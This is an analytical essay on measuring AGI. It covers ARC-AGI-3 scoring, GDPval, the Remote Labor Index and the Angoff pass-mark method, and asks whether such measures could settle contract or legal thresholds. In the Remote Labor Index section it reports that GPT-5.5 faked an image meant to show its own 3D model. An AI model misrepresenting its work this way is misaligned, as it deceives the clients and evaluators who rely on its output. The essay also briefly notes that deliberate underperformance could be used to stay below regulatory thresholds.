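The score compares the number of moves a system makes with the number that people need on their first attempt. If people need $h$ moves to complete a level and the system needs $a$, the system's score for the level is

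$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, so the last counts most.

This scoring rule combines how many levels a system completes with how efficiently it completes them, which we might want to measure separately. A system that completes all five levels using twice as many moves as people scores 25%. A system that matches people on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, even though it learned less of the game.

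When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. A typical person would therefore probably score well below 100%. The score counts only moves, so a system can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

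### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

AI systems improved on ARC-AGI-3 much faster than on the earlier versions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% in the spring. The July figure below comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures come from Faisal. With the provider adapter, models keep their internal reasoning between moves.

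| Date in 2026 | System | ARC Prize's standard setup | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

In September, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan ahead. This looks like learning in a fairly ordinary sense, at least within a game.

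ARC Prize nevertheless warns that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is an AGI, as the AGI Society notes. ARC Prize designs each version of the benchmark to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and its standard for AGI, which is human efficiency at learning any skill. A system that passes has closed only the part of the gap that the designers knew how to test. They are now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

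Failure is also ambiguous. ARC Prize reported that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Without changing the models, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program and test it. The low scores in the spring therefore showed that models couldn't learn these games unaided, but not that they lacked every ability the games require.

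### Can anyone guarantee that a task is new?

Models can't memorise secret games, as ARC Prize (2026) points out. But as with other private tests, developers can still train on similar material, and ARC Prize thinks this is how earlier versions of its test lost their value. The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since a preview in July 2025. ARC Prize tries to keep systems built specially for the test out of its official results, but it can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model.

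The jump from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September could reflect practice on similar games, better use of notes, a better ability to learn, or some combination. The scores alone don't show which. Pure memorisation is unlikely because the private games differ from the public ones, but the designers checked for novelty by comparing the games with one another and with existing video games. They couldn't compare them with training data that outsiders haven't seen.

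This is a serious problem for Chollet's definition in particular, because applying it requires knowing a system's prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the first move of a game, which leaves out everything the model learned in training. It also leaves out a person's upbringing, but we know roughly what that includes, and it rarely involves millions of practice puzzles. Gignac and Szodorai's worry that AI tests measure achievement instead of intelligence therefore applies here too, though less than to an exam with published questions. Testing a model on new games in an unpublished format, created after its training had finished, would give better evidence.

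### Do grid puzzles represent learning in general?

Even if every game is new, all the games belong to one family. Systems with very little breadth have done quite well on earlier versions of ARC-AGI. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles for an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. These are impressive examples of efficient learning, but Vakde's model can only do grid puzzles.

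ARC-AGI-3 is harder to pass with such a narrow system, but it too leaves out some kinds of learning, including learning from language, from other people and from physical practice. It also barely tests whether learning lasts. The median human attempt took 7.4 minutes, so a system could master every game and remember nothing the next day. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the ARC tests to diagnose particular strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, without treating them as a definition of it. This use is more defensible than treating the score as a measure of general learning ability.

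A narrow puzzle test can indicate a person's broader ability because its scores correlate with scores on many other tests. Researchers could look for the same pattern in how AI systems learn. They would measure how much practice each system needs to learn an invented language, an unfamiliar piece of software, a new branch of mathematics and a set of ARC games, then correlate the results across systems. If the systems that needed few moves in the games also needed little practice on the other tasks, the games would be a reasonable proxy for learning in general.

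## Could a contract or law rest on any of these measures?

A measure can be good enough for research but not for a contract. Researchers can report a range, argue about what it means and revise it next year, but a court has to decide whether a payment is due. Drug companies often agree that a licence payment is due when a regulator approves the drug. Both sides know in advance which drug and which regulator they mean, and neither side decides whether the drug is approved.

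### What a trigger needs

A clause about general AI would need the same certainty on five points:

- **The test-taker.** The clause has to specify the version of the model, its harness and its budget. GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, would fall on opposite sides of many thresholds.
- **The test.** Both sides need to know which tasks count, and what happens if some of them leak into training data.
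- **The threshold.** This includes rules for ties, measurement error and repeated attempts. If a system that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance.
- **The decision-maker.** It should be someone who gains nothing from either result, and the losing side needs a way to appeal.
- **Gaming.** A company that gains from a pass can train its system on similar tasks. A company that gains from a fail can make its system do badly on purpose, which may be harder to detect.

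The last point matters most for regulation, because developers usually want to stay below a threshold that brings new duties. Computation has an advantage as a measure because a developer can't reduce the amount it has already used by having the model answer questions badly.

### How one framework rates the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a procedure for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a dispute. It rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based on CHC theory, represents the psychometric family, and Chollet's represents the learning family.

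| Criterion | Psychometric profile | Efficient learning | DeepMind's levels | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a test whose result competent people would agree on | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Requires breadth | High | High | High | Partial |
| Makes clear whether the system must act autonomously | Partial | Partial | High | Partial |
| Specifies the standard of comparison | High | High | Partial | Partial |
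| Keeps its meaning over time | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Definitions that only require a system to beat people at "most cognitive tasks" did worst. They got a partial rating for testability and low ratings for everything else, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks afterwards.

Two of the high ratings for the psychometric definition look generous. Aguilera Briones rates it high for testability because human test batteries have standard procedures, but Hendrycks and colleagues let graders choose their own tests and accept that two graders may disagree. The definition also gets a high rating for its standard of comparison, the well-educated adult, although no sample of such adults has taken the whole battery. Aguilera Briones does warn that a high rating for testability means only that others can repeat the procedure, not that the tests measure the same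 ability in people and machines.

The framework also has no criterion for whether a definition specifies the test-taker, so a definition could get top ratings without specifying a harness. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree.

A separate audit of authority covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't score this audit, because a company's interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong. The audit found that the people who wrote the psychometric definition also certify the verdict, with no outside verification or appeal. Under the charter, nobody has the job of certifying it.

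### A place among test-takers, or a list of tasks

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two ways to interpret a test score. A norm-referenced score ranks a person against other test-takers, as an IQ score does. A criterion-referenced score shows whether the person can do certain things, as a driving test does. Everyone who takes a driving test can pass, but only half of the population can have an above-average IQ.

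A system's position on a general factor is norm-referenced, meaning that it is relative to other AI systems. This makes it a poor trigger for a contract or law, because some system always comes first, even if all of them are weak. DeepMind's levels are relative to people, who are a more stable comparison group but not a fixed one. If adults start doing the test tasks with AI tools, the 90th percentile of skilled adults will rise.

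A system can rank above all others and still fail a fixed standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI employees do in their jobs. None met Epoch AI's standard for its staff, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Criterion-referenced scores also avoid much of the trouble with measurement invariance. Suppose a system completes 130 of 240 freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work. That result describes performance on those projects, so it holds even if people succeed through design skill and the machine succeeds through recall. Invariance matters again when someone concludes that the system has more design ability than a freelancer and will therefore do well on other projects too, because that conclusion depends on the projects measuring the same ability in both.

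### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Since many definitions of AGI refer to work, the most direct criterion-referenced test is a sample of work. OpenAI's version, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other experts compare a model's output with a professional's and explain their preference.

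OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that the model won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that AI had already met a standard close to the charter's, at least for office work.

The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

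*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 therefore matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one work sample and 6% in the other.

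GDPval consists of well-specified office tasks, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require 3D models, video or audio, and the AI has to deliver everything the client ordered. Early failures on the Remote Labor Index were mostly amateurish or incomplete work. One of GPT-5.5's failures was closer to cheating, because it used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its own 3D model. The actual model was crude and malformed.

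The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes partly from a change in test conditions. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also chose the best available harness for each developer's models and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. These changes are sensible for finding out what a model can do, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

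The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%. Such a judge would be useful for a norm-referenced score, but it would be unsuitable for a contract with a fixed threshold because it can pass far more projects than people would.

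AI systems' success on these projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer. METR's time horizon depends on success falling with task length, so even if a threshold in hours worked for software, it would not work for freelance work in general.

### Which work counts?

Neither test covers all "economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and projects that involve talking to the client or whose results take a long time to judge. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that physical tasks make up 34% of working hours in American jobs and that robots can already do three quarters of these tasks, although mostly in limited settings and rarely at a competitive price. A system without a body can't do physical tasks, so to outperform people at most work, measured in hours, it would have to outperform them in at least 76% of the remaining hours.

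*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that sampling tasks by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. Its benchmark includes chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government, insurance and real estate. The best model scores 12%. Selecting fields this way is reasonable for tracking the strongest models, but a contract based on GDPx would set a much higher bar than one based on GDPval, even if both contracts used the phrase "economically valuable work".

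The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage took a different approach when they made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
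5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary user's description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would count success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a major prize, so a system that passes must do at least one thing that very few people ever do. This makes the test far stricter than a comparison with an educated adult. It would also be hard to apply consistently as a legal standard, because a computer can settle the tenth task but two honest judges could disagree for years about whether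 a screenplay passes.

### What work samples predict in people

Employers have long used both work samples and general ability tests to choose staff. Psychologists evaluate such tests by their validity, here meaning the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. In an influential 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the validity of work samples at 0.54 and of general ability tests at 0.51.

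*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered these figures to 0.33 and 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, had the highest figure, at 0.42. The revision concerns a statistical correction. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired the top scorers, those people's scores differ little, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had made large adjustments even for studies of existing employees, where hiring had hardly narrowed the range of scores. Some personnel psychologists think the new estimates are too low.

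For people, a sample of the job and a test of general ability predict performance about equally well, and neither predicts it very well. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, a validity of 0.33 means that someone with an above-average score has a 61% chance of being an above-average worker. A test with that validity helps an employer who hires hundreds of people, since small advantages add up, but it would be a weak basis for judging a single AI system.

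The two kinds of test also rely on different assumptions. An ability test predicts job performance because people with the abilities it measures also tend to learn and do the job well. Researchers would have to establish that connection again for AI systems. A work sample relies less on such a connection because it contains part of the job, but employers still infer the rest from what they know about people. For example, they assume that an applicant who writes an excellent sales letter can also remember a customer's name the next day. They would have to test an AI system's memory separately.

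### How to set a pass mark

A work sample still needs a pass mark, and exam boards have a standard procedure for setting one, called the Angoff method. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each expert then estimates, question by question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of these estimates is that expert's pass mark, and the panel's pass mark is the average across experts.

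Suppose a test has four tasks, and one expert puts the borderline candidate's chances of success on them at 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. These add up to a pass mark of 2.6 out of 4. If two other experts arrive at 2.2 and 2.7, the panel's pass mark is the average, 2.5, or 62.5%. Experts usually discuss their differences, look at how real candidates performed, and revise their estimates.

The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned in 2025 could have described a borderline professional, estimated how often that person's work would satisfy a client on each project, and published the pass mark before testing any system. OpenAI's leaders have preferred the opposite order for another goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point.

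An Angoff panel would have to imagine a borderline person when setting the pass mark. Experienced teachers know roughly which questions weak students get wrong, though even they often misjudge how hard a question is. Nobody has comparable experience of machines that only just count as general, and questions that one AI system gets wrong may be easy for the next.

The procedure would also correct two misleading reference points. The Remote Labor Index compares the AI with a professional whose work the client had already accepted, so 100% isn't the human level. Another competent freelancer would presumably fail some projects, but nobody has measured how many. On GDPval, a score of 50% means the model and the professional are equal only if there are no ties. If experts call 20% of comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each win 40% and score 60% on "wins or ties".

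A pass mark also depends on whether good parts of the work can make up for bad ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models by the share of an employer's requirements that their work met. The two best averaged 65%, a comfortable pass in many exams, but the employer would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer and then reported their failures as a finding. The researchers also removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing such tasks is a good way to track what AI still can't do, but a contract can't use a test that drops tasks once a system has learned them.

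### One clause, two measures

Consider an invented clause in a licence agreement:

> Licence fees end when a single AI system performs most economically valuable remote work at least as well as a qualified professional.

The company paying the fees wants this to happen early, and the company receiving them wants it to happen late. Version A of the contract requires, as proof, an automation rate above 50% on the Remote Labor Index. Version B requires an AGI Score of at least 90% on the ability profile of Hendrycks and colleagues.

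Version A gives a clear answer for the published results, because 15.8% is nowhere near 50%. The disputes would begin as systems approached the threshold:

- **Is it a single system?** The July results came from a model, a harness and a second agent that criticised the first. The company receiving the fees would say that this makes two systems.
- **How many projects are there?** Scale Labs explains that official scores use 230 private projects, but the published percentages fit a total of 240. For example, 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240.
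- **Which publication counts?** Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported Fable 5's rate as 16.1% in July, while the Center for AI Safety's page gives 15.8%. With a threshold of 16%, the fees would depend on which figure the contract meant.
- **Does "most" refer to projects or money?** The projects are worth $143,991 in total, but half of them are worth $200 or less. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have a rate of 50% and earn at most 17% of the money.
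- **Would the evaluators agree?** Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. There would be many more close calls near the threshold.

With 240 projects, a measured rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about six points. If the paying company must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 50%, it needs a measured rate of about 57% to end the fees. If the other company must instead show that the true rate is below 50%, any measured rate above about 44% would end them. The contract should therefore specify which company has the burden of proof.

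Under version B, the two companies would first argue about who does the grading and with which tests, and then about the harness. A system that keeps written notes between conversations might get some or all of the ten points for long-term memory storage, or none if the grader considers notes a workaround. The grader's decision could move a system from 82% to 92%. The paying company could also object that a system shouldn't lose marks for a poor sense of rhythm when the clause is about remote work.

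Even an undisputed score of 90% would not show that the clause's condition was true, because the score measures abilities and the clause is about work. Someone would have to show that the abilities lead to the work in machines as they do in people. GPT-5, for example, has an AGI Score of 57% but completed only four of the 240 freelance projects, or 1.67%. If both versions had set their threshold at 50%, GPT-5 would have ended the fees under version B but not under version A.

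Version A is the better contract, mainly because its score is at least based on work. Its drafters could settle most of the disputes in advance by specifying the harness, budget, number of projects and evaluators, but not the dispute over whether 240 freelance projects represent "most economically valuable remote work". They would do better to delete those words and make the fees depend on the test result alone, which would make the clause enforceable but mean it was no longer about general AI.

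### Should anyone want such a threshold?

Supporters of a measurable threshold argue that without one, interested parties would decide. In September, the AGI Society had no agreed standard for judging claims that AGI had arrived. OpenAI also chose which results to publish. Its announcement of Astra had no GDPval score, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out, although GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. A test that both sides had agreed on in advance would have prevented this.

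Aguilera Briones adds that governments outside the main AI countries often have to regulate with definitions that foreign companies wrote. These governments need to be able to check a definition, dispute it and refuse later changes. This argument supports public control over thresholds more than it supports any particular threshold, and Aguilera Briones doubts that any definition is free of interests.

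Others would drop the term "AGI" from contracts and laws, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their agreement. Some researchers go further and argue that people disagree about AGI because they value different abilities, so no test could settle their disagreement.

A third option is to regulate particular capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and had the released model refuse requests such as writing a working attack on a known weakness. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether Astra was an AGI or consider its ability at unrelated tasks such as screenwriting.

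Capability thresholds have some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI wrote this one, decides when a model has reached it, and can change it. A model's score also depends on the test. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities but 39% on a set from the previous three months, perhaps because some of the older ones were in its training data or because the newer ones were harder.

But a safety rule can tolerate more false alarms than a payment clause. If a test wrongly suggests that a model can break into well-protected computers, the developer adds safeguards it didn't need. A company loses money it was owed if a wrong test result ends a licence. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes definitions that settle disputes, which must avoid false alarms, from definitions that trigger protection early, which can accept some.

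A law that lists dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and people can use a general-purpose model in ways that neither its developer nor the legislators foresaw. This is a good reason to keep a broad category such as the EU's in law, even if a rough proxy like computation sets its boundary.
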